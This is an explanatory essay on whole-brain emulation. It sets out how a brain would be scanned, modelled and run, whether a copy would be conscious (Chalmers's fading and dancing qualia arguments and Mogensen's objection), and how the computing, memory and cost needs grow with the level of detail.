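# Whole-Brain Emulation Without a Theory of Consciousness, and What Such a Theory Would Save

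## What is whole-brain emulation, and why is it called brute force?

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed method of copying a mind into a computer. Engineers would scan a particular brain in fine physical detail, turn the scan into a software model, and run the model so that it behaves in essentially the same way as the brain did. When the aim is to copy the scanned person's mind, people call the result a mind upload. Nobody has made one, and the most advanced working models are of worms and flies. Work on mouse and human brains has produced only proofs of concept.

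The field still works from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap that came out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in 2007. The idea is older. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) compared uploading to moving a program onto a new kind of machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, provided she understands the language it is written in. Hanson bet that neuroscience might produce good models of synapses and single cells well before anyone could explain how a whole brain thinks, and that those models would be enough for uploading.

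### From brain to running model

The first step is the scan, which destroys the brain in most versions of the plan. Technicians chemically fix the tissue to preserve its structure, cut it into very thin sections and image them under a microscope. In 2010, Kenneth Hayworth proposed a version of this for people who have their brains preserved at death in the hope of later revival. He suggested embedding the fixed brain, slicing it, imaging the slices with an electron microscope and building the emulation from the images. Some critics object that such a scan would contain no molecular information, according to *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025). Sandberg and Bostrom had the same worry, because electron microscopy was the only method they knew of that could resolve the connections between neurons, and it reveals little about the chemistry there.

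The second step starts with an enormous stack of images. Software corrects the distortions, fills in lost data and traces each neuron's branches from slice to slice. It then has to find the synapses, sort the cells into types and estimate quantities that the images don't show directly, such as how strongly one neuron drives another. The result is a database of parts, connections and settings for this one brain. Simulating the brain also requires component rules, which describe how a neuron or synapse responds to its inputs and changes over time. These rules come from laboratory neuroscience and would be much the same for everybody, so everything specific to one person has to come from the scan.

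The third step is to run the model. A brain emulator updates the state of every part from moment to moment and sends motor signals to a simulated body, which moves in a simulated environment and returns sensory signals. A robot could serve as the body instead. The body can be crude at first, but Sandberg and Bostrom treat it as necessary for long-running human copies, because people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days.

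Researchers now usually add a step before all of these, which is to record activity in the living brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, want these recordings both to determine settings that the anatomy leaves open and to test the finished model. This is a problem for anyone hoping to be uploaded from a preserved brain, which has no activity left to record. They propose learning how structure predicts function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying the results to bigger brains. Nobody yet knows how to infer function reliably from structure alone.

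Eon Systems has taken a fruit fly through a simple version of the sequence. The company started with an existing connectome of the fly's brain, a map of which neurons connect to which, and set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses. It labelled neurons as excitatory or inhibitory and gave them all the same basic rule: add up the inputs, let the charge leak away, and fire on crossing a threshold. The model then drove a fly body in a physics simulator. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) reports a "behavior accuracy" of 91%. That is impressive for such a simple model, but the figure measures only behaviour, which doesn't settle by itself whether a model is an emulation.

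### Emulation and simulation

In ordinary speech the two words are near-synonyms. Sandberg and Bostrom separate them: a simulation matches what a system puts out, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that output, at some chosen level of detail. They give a formal version. Suppose a system has a state *x*, which changes under inputs *I* by a rule *f* and produces outputs *O* by a rule *g*:

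*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A model has its own state *X*, rule of change *F* and output rule *G*. It simulates the system if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the system if *F* is also the same as the system's rule *f*, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This extra condition rules out a model whose states change in a quite different way but whose *G* is clever enough to produce the right outputs.

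No model of a brain could pass even the first test if it were applied strictly. Networks of just three neurons can be chaotic, which means that a tiny error in the starting state grows until the copy no longer matches the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. A copy that meets this standard will do something the original might have done, though not exactly what it would have done.

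Zanichelli and colleagues keep this distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may write just like the diarist. But if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that there isn't one. There is a much stronger case for calling the fly model an emulation, since its wiring comes from a real fly. But we can't tell from a behaviour score whether using one generic rule for every neuron keeps enough of what goes on inside the animal.

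The term "emulation" comes from computing. An emulator of an old games console reproduces what the original processor and memory did to a game's data and ignores the electrical behaviour of the transistors. The game runs from its own unaltered code, and the emulator's programmer need not know how the game works. Engineers rescued the physicist Stephen Hawking's synthetic voice in this way. One of them recounts in *Professor Hawking's Voice* that they had schematics for the old speech board but not the source code of its program, so they emulated the board, ran the same program on it and got the same voice.

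Game consoles also show how much more computing power accurate emulation can require. According to an article excerpted in Slashdot's *A Quest For the Perfect SNES Emulator*, rough emulation of the Super Nintendo needs a 25 MHz processor, while accurate emulation needs one of up to 3 GHz, or 120 times the clock speed. The extra speed mostly corrects small errors. In one rough emulator, for example, the spinning triangles at the start of a Zelda game stopped turning too early.

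The comparison has an important limit, because people designed the console to keep its logic separate from the electrical detail beneath. We have no schematics for the brain, and whether it has a similar division, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, is an open scientific question.

### Computing power in place of understanding

A brute-force method in computing works through steps that a cleverer method would avoid. Whole-brain emulation is brute force in that it uses computing power and data in place of understanding. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish knowing how a piece of cortex is organised and responds to signals from knowing why it is organised that way. Emulation depends mainly on the first. They think it entirely possible that scientists could learn everything about the brain's parts and how they interact, and still have no idea how these produce consciousness or intelligence.

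Steven Byrnes, who doubts that brute-force emulation will work, gives probably the clearest picture of it in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. The source code of a brute-force upload would be a very long list: neuron number 782384364 has such-and-such properties and connects to neuron 935783951 through a synapse of such-and-such a type. If scientists had worked out what the brain is doing, the code would instead contain readable learning algorithms, with variables called things like "value function" and "prediction error vector". These algorithms would still use huge illegible tables to store the details of one person's life.

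Even brute-force emulation requires some understanding, because somebody has to write the component rules, decide which data matter and recognise a copy that has gone wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom say that emulation needs some functional understanding, and claim only that the amount is small compared with what a full explanation of the mind would take.

### Eleven levels of detail

The amount of brute force a copy needs depends on the size of its smallest parts. Sandberg and Bostrom use a scale of eleven levels, adapted from one that John Fiala introduced at the Oxford workshop. Higher-numbered levels have smaller parts, and from level 4 to level 10 each level includes what the previous one represents.

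| Level | Name | What the model represents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information and its processing, as in classic AI | |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions as linked modules | |
| 3 | Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons | A patch of visual cortex as a single firing rate |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual firings and changing synapses | The fruit-fly model, with each neuron a single unit |
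| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages | One neuron as many electrically linked segments |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | The same segments, with the dopamine in each |
| 7 | Proteome | Protein concentrations and gene expression | |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins are assembled | |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where they sit inside the cell | |
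| 10 | Single molecules | Molecule positions and random behaviour | |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | |

The finer the level of detail at which a builder emulates the brain, the less she needs to understand about it and the more computation she needs. At level 1, she would have to know what the brain is computing, which nobody does. At level 10, she would need to understand little beyond molecular mechanics, but the amount of data and processing required would be hopelessly large. The kind of data also changes, from a small amount of very complicated information about mental content to a vast amount of simple information about which molecule is where.

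An informal poll at the workshop put the necessary detail at levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that early emulations might need parts from levels 8 or 9, which later versions could mostly drop. The poll is weak evidence because the participants were estimating something nobody had tested, and several of the thirteen named in the roadmap's acknowledgements were already known for work on uploading or brain preservation.

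Researchers still do not agree on which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and Zanichelli and colleagues list this question among the field's central unsolved problems. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student at MIT who works on brain mapping, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* (2026) that there is no consensus on what "good enough" means. His colleague Davy Deng points out that attempts to emulate the brain activity of the worm *C. elegans* have failed, even though its wiring diagram is well established. He takes this as proof that wiring alone is not enough information.

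### What would count as success

"Good enough" also depends on what the copy is for. Sandberg and Bostrom list success criteria, numbered separately from the levels of detail. The early criteria are milestones: a list of the parts (1a), a complete scan (1b), a database that combines them (2), and a running model that shows basic brain-like activity such as sleep and waking states (3). The later criteria are easy to mistake for one another, which causes most of the confusion about uploading.

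Criterion 4 requires an emulation of a generic human brain, which shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn whatever a human can, but need not resemble anyone in particular. Criterion 5 requires an emulation of an individual brain. Its activity must be closer to the scanned brain's than to any other brain's, and it must keep most of that person's memories and skills. If the brain is an animal's, someone who knew the animal should be able to recognise it. Criterion 6a requires the emulation to fill a social role, such as holding down a human job or, in the most demanding case, passing for the original among people who knew that person.

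Criterion 6b requires the copy to be conscious, with experiences of the same kind as the original brain would have had. Conscious here means phenomenally conscious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) describes phenomenal consciousness as subjective experience, the raw feeling of what it is like to be in a certain state, and contrasts it with access consciousness, where information is available to a system for reasoning, report and action. A copy that meets criterion 5 would have plenty of access consciousness, since it could tell you about its childhood, but this would not establish that it had phenomenal consciousness.

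To meet criterion 6c, the copy must be the same person as the scanned individual. She would have to survive as the copy, so that it would be rational for her to care about its future as her own. A copy could meet 6b but not 6c, in which case she would be dead even though the copy was conscious and had her memories.

People who think a computer could meet 6b usually accept functionalism, the view that mental states depend on how the parts of a system affect one another, not on what the parts are made of. On this view, pain is whatever state plays the role of pain, so a state in silicon could in principle play that role as well as one in neurons. Opponents hold that consciousness needs particular physical or biological properties that running a program doesn't supply.

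Sandberg and Bostrom set aside all the criteria numbered 6, citing the "complexities and conceptual issues of consciousness", and worked on criteria 1 to 5. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues also left consciousness out. That is sensible for engineers, but it means that the estimates of levels 4 to 6 come from people asking what it takes to reproduce a brain's workings and behaviour. A builder who aims at behaviour can compare the copy with the original and add detail until they match, but no comparable test exists for experience. Chandaria and colleagues use the term "critical level" for the level of description on which consciousness depends, and theories of consciousness differ on where it lies. A builder who doesn't know might go several levels finer than behaviour requires, to be safe, and each of those levels needs more computing power. Does ignorance about consciousness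 force the makers of an upload to include more detail, and if so, how much more?

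## Why would copying fine detail spare us from finding what produces experience?

Nobody knows which brain operations produce experience, but defenders of brute-force emulation say we can get around this by copying all of them. Sandberg and Bostrom set consciousness aside and never write out this argument for it, but the assumptions they list contain most of it. The argument has the following steps.

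1. A person's experience depends on some set of operations in her brain, and anything else that carried out the same operations would have the same experience.
2. There is some level of detail at which the activity of the brain's parts fixes all of those operations. A simple rule, or random noise, can stand in for anything finer.
3. A model with the right parts, connections and component rules at that level will carry out all of those operations when it runs.
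4. So the model will have the person's experience, and its builders need not know which operations were responsible.

The premise about experience is philosophical. Anaesthetics and brain injuries show that experience depends on what the brain does, but no experiment can show that a computer doing the same things would feel anything. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that a conscious emulation requires "multiple realizability", the idea that physically different systems can have the same mental state, whereas an emulation that merely fills a social role needs no strong metaphysical assumption. They also think that enough apparent success with emulation would be persuasive evidence for multiple realizability. That seems too hopeful, because people who accept multiple realizability and people who reject it would both expect an emulation to talk convincingly about its feelings.

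The other two premises are mainly empirical, so facts about the brain could prove either false. The premise about levels is scale separation. The premise about the running model combines several assumptions from the roadmap, including that a computer can compute whatever the brain does, at least in every respect that affects behaviour, and that scientists can understand the smallest modelled parts well enough to simulate them accurately. The roadmap also lists non-organicism, the assumption that most makes brute force attractive.

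### Knowing the parts but not the whole

The central claim of brute force is that knowing the brain's parts and how they interact is enough. In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom call this non-organicism and illustrate it with brain rhythms. Suppose the brain binds separate features into one concept by making groups of neurons oscillate in step. A modeller who has never heard of this theory writes down how each neuron responds to its inputs, connects the neurons as the scan shows, and runs the model. If her rules are right, the simulated neurons will oscillate in step anyway. The same should go for whatever produces experience.

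In *Misbehaving Machines* (2011), the philosopher Corry Shores explains the principle with gnats. A single gnat's flight looks random, but a swarm moves smoothly, as though it had a mind of its own. We may be able to reproduce the swarm just by learning how one gnat flies and reacts to its neighbours, then simulating thousands of them.

Alongside his comparison with moving a program onto a new machine, Hanson gave a reason to expect the brain's parts to have rules simple enough to write down. Ordinary physics and biochemistry work locally, he argued, and brain states survive small disturbances, so there should be some "good enough" model of each small unit, though it might be hard to find. He also wrote that an upload must act as if it feels, since it must act like the original brain, and that many people will therefore believe that it does feel. He may well be right about what people would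 believe, but this gives us no reason to think the belief would be true.

Shores also raises an objection to non-organicism. Todd Feinberg holds that no layer of the brain ranks above the rest. When you recognise your grandmother, the neurons that register the whole visual field, those that pick out lines and shapes, and the cell that fires only for her must all work at once. Shores argues that if Feinberg is right, we would have to understand the higher levels before we could program the lower ones. He also cites Thompson, Varela and Rosch, who compare the brain to a cocktail party conversation, in which what each person does eventually depends on what everyone else is doing.

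This doesn't follow, because densely connected parts can still each have a rule of their own. You could simulate a cocktail party from the guests up if you knew how each guest responds to what she hears, even if the result were hard to work out by hand. The objection would succeed if a neuron's firing depended on the state of the whole brain by some route other than the signals, chemicals and electric fields that reach it. The neuroscientist Roger Sperry held that conscious properties in turn control the nerve impulses that give rise to them, which can sound like the same claim. If that control were more than the parts acting on one another, neurons would sometimes fire in ways that their inputs couldn't explain, and Shores cites no such case.

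### Does the brain have a level to copy at?

Knowing how the parts work helps only if a modeller can stop at some size of part. Sandberg and Bostrom give two examples of systems where this is possible. In a laser, atoms interacting with an oscillating electromagnetic field produce larger patterns of light that grow and decay. A physicist can simulate those patterns accurately without including any atoms, because the atomic events happen on a very different scale. The other example is the computer, which an emulator can reproduce without the electrical detail, as with the games console.

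*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* gives turbulence as a counterexample. A turbulent fluid has no gap between scales, so nobody can predict its large movements without simulating the small ones. The paper accepts that whole-brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain were like this at every scale.

They suggest several places where the brain might have a gap. One is the synapse, where a simple model of how signals and connection strengths change might replace the detailed chemistry. Another is between single molecules and concentrations of molecules. They think a gap as high up as the minicolumn, a small group of neurons in the cortex, is less likely. If the gap were there, individual neurons wouldn't matter. They think a gap at the scale of atoms is likely, but emulating the brain at that scale would demand enormous computing power.

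Scale separation can hold even though tiny events in the nervous system sometimes have large effects. Stimulating individual neurons can influence a sensory decision, which suggests that a model should be no coarser than neurons but gives no reason to make it finer. People can sometimes see a single photon, but the photon is an input, and a model built from whole cells could include a rule for how a cell in the eye responds to one.

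A more serious objection comes from a series of posts on the online forum LessWrong against computational functionalism, the view that the mind is a program run by the brain. One of them, *Is the mind a program?* (EuanMcLean, 2024), argues that the brain probably has no clean division between software and hardware. Engineers separated the two in computers so that the same program could run on different machines. Brains never have to download a new program, so the division would have brought them no benefit, and maintaining it would have used extra energy. Brain-inspired chips that separate software and hardware less cleanly can be 10,000 times more energy efficient than ordinary processors. EuanMcLean compares natural selection to a hasty programmer who adds each feature by patching a few lines into existing functions, until every part of the code depends on every other part.

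His main biological example is ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. ATP also carries signals, so an emulation may not be able to leave it out the way a games console emulator leaves out the power supply. Drawing on a 2022 paper by the philosopher Rosa Cao, he describes how ATP spreads waves of calcium through astrocytes, a type of non-neuronal brain cell, and how these waves alter the activity of neurons. ATP breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits firing and seems to be the main thing that makes mammals sleepy. Neurons also turn ATP into cyclic AMP, which can change their response to the next stimulus in less than a second and helps regulate how much neurotransmitter they release. A modeller who adds ATP must then add whatever affects it, such as ion channels and small changes in temperature, and the model may become too large for any computer on Earth to run.

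Several readers disagreed in the comments under the post. Seth Herd, who had a 23-year career in computational neuroscience, wrote that he still largely believes the neuron doctrine, the view that the mind consists of patterns of firing neurons. He thinks that most of the brain's other machinery keeps information flowing between neurons and that the rest would take relatively little computing power to simulate. He added that if consciousness needed all of the interactions on the list, it would be so fragile that we would pass out in a magnetic field or whenever our electrolytes were off balance. EuanMcLean asked him for up-to-date reading in defence of the doctrine. Herd couldn't name any, and said that hardly anyone had bothered to write it because almost everyone accepts the doctrine. His reply is some evidence of what neuroscientists assume, but it supports the doctrine much less than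 a test would.

Steven Byrnes, although sceptical of brute-force uploading, also objected. Suppose someone sets your building's thermostat to 20.1°C instead of 20°C. A few synapses release their chemicals differently, the differences grow, and eventually you are having quite different thoughts. You are still you, and your experience is still of the same kind. So a copy that can't reproduce your exact train of thought may have lost nothing important. EuanMcLean replied that he was disputing the claim that a practical simulation would have the *same* experience as the brain, and was leaving open whether a simulation could be conscious at all. He conceded that the evidence for each mechanism is tenuous on its own, but argued that there are so many mechanisms that at least one probably matters.

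I think the critics are right, but only up to a point. Fine-scale events can add noise to the coarser level or carry information to it. A modeller can safely replace one source of noise with another, but can't do that with information. The link between ATP and sleepiness looks like information. But ATP is a metabolite, and a level 6 model already includes metabolite concentrations. So the example is a reason to model at the finer end of the range the Oxford workshop favoured, which is still far coarser than tracking single molecules, unless averages over a small patch of tissue aren't good enough.

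Natural selection can also be an argument for scale separation. A brain has to keep working through fevers, missed meals and poor sleep, so selection should favour operations that don't depend on accidental molecular details. The brain therefore probably has some approximate separation, though a much messier one than a computer's. Nobody has shown where it lies, although the failed attempts to emulate *C. elegans* suggest that wiring alone is too coarse.

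### Replacing neurons one at a time

If a good level of detail exists and engineers copy a brain at that level, we still need a reason to think the copy has the original's experience as well as its operations. The best-known argument comes from the philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. He defends a principle of organisational invariance: any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious system, at a fine enough grain, has exactly the same kind of experiences.

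A functional organisation consists of a number of components, the possible states of each, and rules for the outputs and for how each component's next state depends on the inputs and on the previous states of all the components. It doesn't specify what the components are made of. This is very close to what Sandberg and Bostrom require of an emulation, so if the principle is true, a good enough emulation of a conscious brain is conscious.

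Chalmers assumes that the principle is false and argues that something absurd follows. In his thought experiment, Robot is a silicon system with exactly Chalmers's functional organisation but no experience. A chip replaces one of Chalmers's neurons, taking in the same electrical and chemical signals and sending out the same ones. Another chip replaces the neuron next to it, and the process continues until his whole brain is silicon and he has become a copy of Robot. His behaviour never changes, but his experience is vivid at the start and absent at the end, so it must either disappear at a single step or fade along the way.

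If experience disappears at a single step, all of it depends on one neuron, and surgeons could turn it on and off by swapping that neuron and its chip back and forth. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe because no known fundamental law has such a sudden jump. In a later essay, *Mind Uploading* (2014), drawn from a longer 2010 paper, he adds that the surgeons could replace the crucial neuron in ten or more pieces. Either experience fades as they do so, or it depends on one of the pieces, which they could divide again.

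Suppose instead that experience fades gradually along the series. Joe, who is halfway through it, is watching a basketball game. The players' uniforms are bright red and yellow, but he experiences tepid pink and murky brown. He still says that the colours are vivid, and by any test of how he processes information, he believes it. He thinks as clearly as anyone but is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. People with blindness denial are also badly wrong about their experience, but their reasoning is impaired and Joe's isn't. Chalmers concludes that experience probably doesn't fade, which would mean that Robot was conscious all along.

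John Searle thought that someone in Joe's position might notice the change but be unable to report it. He imagined a patient who wants to cry out that he is going blind, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that this horrified thought could not occur anywhere in the patient's head, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the chips, and nobody supposes that the chips are having the thought for him.

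So far the argument shows at most that Robot has some experience. It might still see blue where Chalmers sees red. To rule this out, Chalmers divides the series into ten stages, each of which replaces a tenth of the brain. Red and blue are so different that at least one pair of neighbouring stages must have noticeably different experiences. He imagines taking the silicon circuit that makes the difference and installing it in the head of the first person in that pair, with a switch between it and the neural circuit it duplicates. Each time the person flips the switch, his experience of the apple in front of him changes between red and blue. Yet he notices nothing, even if he is paying full attention, because his functional organisation stays the same, and so does everything he is disposed to think or say. Chalmers calls this "dancing qualia" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience) and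 in 1995 thought it even harder to accept than fading qualia. By 2010 he considered the fading argument stronger.

Both arguments concern what happens under the actual laws of nature. They leave it logically possible for a functional copy to lack experience, but an engineer doesn't need to rule that out.

The main recent objection, in Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), describes an alternative to both sudden disappearance and fading. Suppose that experience is biological, and that the experience of watching the game simply is one particular pattern of activity across the whole brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it still counts as a pattern of *brain* activity. There is no sharp line, just as there is no exact number of grains that makes a heap. So at the halfway point it is indeterminate whether Joe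 has his original vivid experience, and he definitely has no other. He therefore isn't seeing murky brown and calling it yellow, which is the bizarre mistake that the argument depends on, and there is no single neuron whose replacement switches off his experience.

In 1995 Chalmers had already denied that his argument was a version of the heap puzzle, saying that he allows for intermediate cases and rejects them for independent reasons. That doesn't answer Mogensen's objection, because Mogensen denies that the intermediate cases involve faded experience. A better reply attacks the assumption that each experience is a pattern across the whole brain, which Mogensen admits is controversial. If visual experience depends on activity in the visual areas alone, surgeons could replace those areas first. Joe would then hear the crowd as clearly as ever and see nothing, but he would make the same bizarre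 mistake of sincerely insisting that he could see the uniforms. However, Mogensen thinks such local theories also cast doubt on Chalmers's assumption that people can know their own experience well.

So the replacement argument isn't a proof. Someone who already believes that consciousness is biological can reject its conclusion without absurdity, and according to some theories of consciousness, running a program could never be enough to produce it. But the objection gives people who don't already hold the biological view no new reason to think that neurons are special.

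### Choosing the level

Organisational invariance applies only "at a fine enough grain", so a builder needs to know how fine that is. Chalmers says it must be fine enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. He thinks the level of neurons is probably sufficient and a coarser one might also work. If he is right, a builder without a theory of consciousness can copy the organisation behind the brain's behaviour, at a level fine enough to get that behaviour right, and the experience will come too. She would not need to add several finer levels for safety.

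The engineer still has to find out what belongs to that organisation, whereas Chalmers can simply stipulate in his thought experiment that everything relevant is included. He says that if glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells, play a significant role, the imaginary surgeons will replace them as well. His later essay treats the parts inside neurons in the same way, "to the extent that these are relevant". The engineer also has to hope that a non-biological copy of the relevant organisation is possible. As Mogensen points out, organisational invariance would still be true if only living brain tissue could do the job of living brain tissue, but it would then be no help to anyone who wanted to be uploaded.

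The numbered argument has a similar gap. It assumes that a suitable level exists, but a builder has to pick one. If she models each synapse by its effect on signals and connection strengths, she assumes that the chemistry inside it matters to experience only through those effects. If she leaves out the brain's electric fields, she assumes that experience doesn't depend on them. Both assumptions are claims about what produces experience, although they only rule things out. She can check them against the copy's behaviour, but that is evidence about its experience only if something like organisational invariance is true.

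Even so, her guess is much easier than naming the operations that produce experience. If she copies every neuron and synapse correctly, she doesn't have to choose between a theory that ties consciousness to feedback within the visual cortex and one that ties it to signals broadcast across the whole brain, because the copy will contain both. The finer the detail she copies, the fewer theories she has to assume are false. Sandberg and Bostrom say that a simulation of every particle in the brain would plausibly be enough even if consciousness depends on quantum effects. At that level she would have to guess almost nothing, but she could not run the model.

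Picking too fine a level wastes computing power, but picking too coarse a level may produce something that talks and acts like the original person and feels nothing. How much extra detail she can include as a precaution depends on how steeply the required computing power rises from one level to the next.

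## What does an emulation cost at each level of detail?

An emulation has four costs: scanning the brain, measuring the rules its components follow, fitting the model's settings to that brain, and running the model. Every new person needs a new scan, but measuring the component rules is mostly a one-off expense, because people share them. Each brain also needs its own fitting, though a method that worked on one would make the next cheaper. Running costs continue for as long as the emulation runs. Extra detail raises the running cost enormously but affects the other three quite differently, so a builder who wants to add a level of detail to be safe has to consider each cost separately.

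### Running the model

The running cost comes from a simple formula:

running cost = number of parts × operations per part per step × steps per second

An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one addition, and a step is one update of the model. The estimates give the computing power needed, in arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s), for an emulation running in real time. One running at a tenth of that speed needs a tenth of the computing power.

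Sandberg and Bostrom filled in the formula for a human brain and also estimated how much memory the model would take up. These are their figures for five of the levels:

| Level | Parts | Operations per part per step | Steps per second | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, neuron populations | 10¹³ connections | 1 | 10² | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| 4, spiking neurons | 10¹¹ neurons, 10¹⁵ connections | 10 | 10³ | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
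| 5, electrophysiology | 10¹⁵ compartments | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²² | 10,000 |
| 6, metabolome | 10¹⁸ concentrations | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ | 1,000,000 |
| 10, single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 10³ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

At level 3, for example, 10¹³ connections each need one operation 100 times a second, which comes to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The table gives 10¹⁸ for level 4, but the other numbers in that row multiply to 10¹⁹ if you count connections and 10¹⁵ if you count only neurons. The level 5 figure accounts for the number of compartments (the electrically linked segments of a neuron) but not for the ten variables in each one. Sandberg and Bostrom call all these estimates "quite debatable", so an error of a factor of ten in either direction would not be surprising.

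The gaps between levels are much bigger than that. The Oxford workshop favoured levels 4 to 6, and across that range the computing power needed rises by a factor of about ten million, or one million if level 4 needs 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, manages about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so it could just about run the level 4 model, going by the table's figure. Level 5 would take nearly 6,000 El Capitans, and level 6 about six million.

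Sandberg and Bostrom also used these factors to estimate when $1 million would buy enough computing power for each level, using one trend for supercomputers and a more cautious one for ordinary computers. Going from level 4 to level 6 delayed that date by 25 years on the first trend and 45 on the second. The supercomputer trend has already proved far too optimistic. On that trend, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would have cost $1 million by 2019, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that supercomputers of El Capitan's class typically cost around $600 million.

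The compute required rises unevenly between levels. Level 7, which adds proteins, needs 10²⁶ FLOP/s, and level 8 needs 10²⁷. Someone who could already run level 6 might therefore add both as a precaution, since this takes a hundred times the compute, a small increase compared with the one from level 4 to level 6. Level 9 needs 10³⁰ FLOP/s and level 10 needs 10⁴³. Level 10 has ten thousand times as many parts to track as level 9, but most of the increase comes from the shorter time steps. Molecules move so quickly that the model needs a billion times as many steps per second.

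### Cheap neurons and expensive synapses

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing resources needed for two scenarios instead of redoing the whole scale. They say the two bracket many of today's modelling efforts. The simpler one uses point neurons, which are single units like those in the fruit-fly model. The other gives every neuron five compartments with their own ion channels, and lets every synapse weaken or strengthen for a few seconds after use.

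The five-compartment scenario needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for a human brain. The same formula shows where it all goes:

- Synapses: 170 trillion × 8 operations × 10,000 steps per second = 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s
- Neurons: 86 billion × 345 operations × 10,000 steps per second = 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The synapses therefore take up about 98% of the computing power, so adding compartments to the neurons increases the total relatively little. If the computing power a neuron needs grows in proportion to its number of compartments, each neuron could have about 230 before the neurons needed as much as the synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues mention that highly detailed models may need hundreds of compartments per neuron. By their figures, that would only roughly double the total.

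The roadmap's estimate for level 5 is about 700 times higher because it assumed around 10,000 compartments per neuron and about fourteen times as much arithmetic in each. Both models belong at level 5, so a single level covers a wide range of computing requirements, depending on the model a builder chooses.

The five-compartment model also omits glial cells, long-term plasticity, and neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole populations of neurons. Without long-term plasticity, the copy could never form a new memory, so it would fail even the test for a generic human emulation, which has to be able to learn.

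Most simulations update every synapse at every step, although a typical neuron in the cortex fires only a few times a second and most of its synapses are idle in between. An event-driven simulation avoids much of this computation by updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it. Intel's Hala Point, a machine built to work this way, has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that event-driven synapses would cut the total by several orders of magnitude, even in the five-compartment scenario. That looks too optimistic, because the neurons would still need an update at every step, which requires 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s however rarely the synapses are active. This limits the reduction to a factor of about 45, which is still large and would bring the arithmetic within reach of El Capitan.

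### Memory and the links between chips

Zanichelli and colleagues now regard memory capacity and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for emulating mammal-sized brains. They report that peak processing speed has tripled every two years, while in the same interval memory speed has grown only 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Memory looked like the easier problem in the 2008 roadmap, where memory requirements grow only 125-fold between levels 4 and 6 while processing requirements grow ten-million-fold.

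Suppose each of 170 trillion synapses takes up 16 bytes. Together they need about 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes), which would fit in El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes of memory. But a simulation that updates every synapse 10,000 times a second also has to read all that data 10,000 times a second. An Nvidia H100, a graphics processor (GPU) widely used for AI, can read about three terabytes a second, so fetching the data would take roughly nine million of them, compared with about 200,000 for the arithmetic.

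Event-driven simulation gets rid of most of this reading, but it doesn't reduce the storage, because the computer must keep the strength of every synapse, even the inactive ones. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) estimates that the strengths alone would take up about one petabyte for a human brain, and warns that more lifelike neurons or synapses would easily overwhelm today's largest supercomputers. That figure assumes 10¹⁵ synapses, about six times the 170 trillion above, so uncertainty about the number of synapses is enough to change the storage estimate several times over.

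Maximilian Schons, who led the project behind the 2025 brain emulation report, uses such figures in *Building Brains on a Computer* to estimate that a mouse brain made of the simplest possible neurons would need about 20 GPUs and a human brain about 20,000. At $2 per GPU per hour, the human emulation would cost $40,000 an hour to run, or about $350 million a year.

That may well be too low. Schons estimates that about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s of processing is needed, so each of the 20,000 chips would have to deliver 5 × 10¹⁴. GPUs reach that speed on the dense, regular arithmetic of AI models, but brain models are sparse and irregular. He expects the chips to spend most of their time moving data, and the largest simulations so far have had this problem.

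### The largest simulations so far

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 GPUs. Simulating roughly five minutes of brain time took about ten hours, or 1/120 of normal speed. Schons blames the slow pace mainly on the links between chips, since each GPU repeatedly had to wait for signals from the others.

The team had to take several shortcuts to run it at all. They gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, five to ten times fewer than a real one has. Nobody has a wiring diagram of a human brain, so they extrapolated the connections from an MRI scan of one author's brain. MRI is far too coarse to show a single neuron or its connections.

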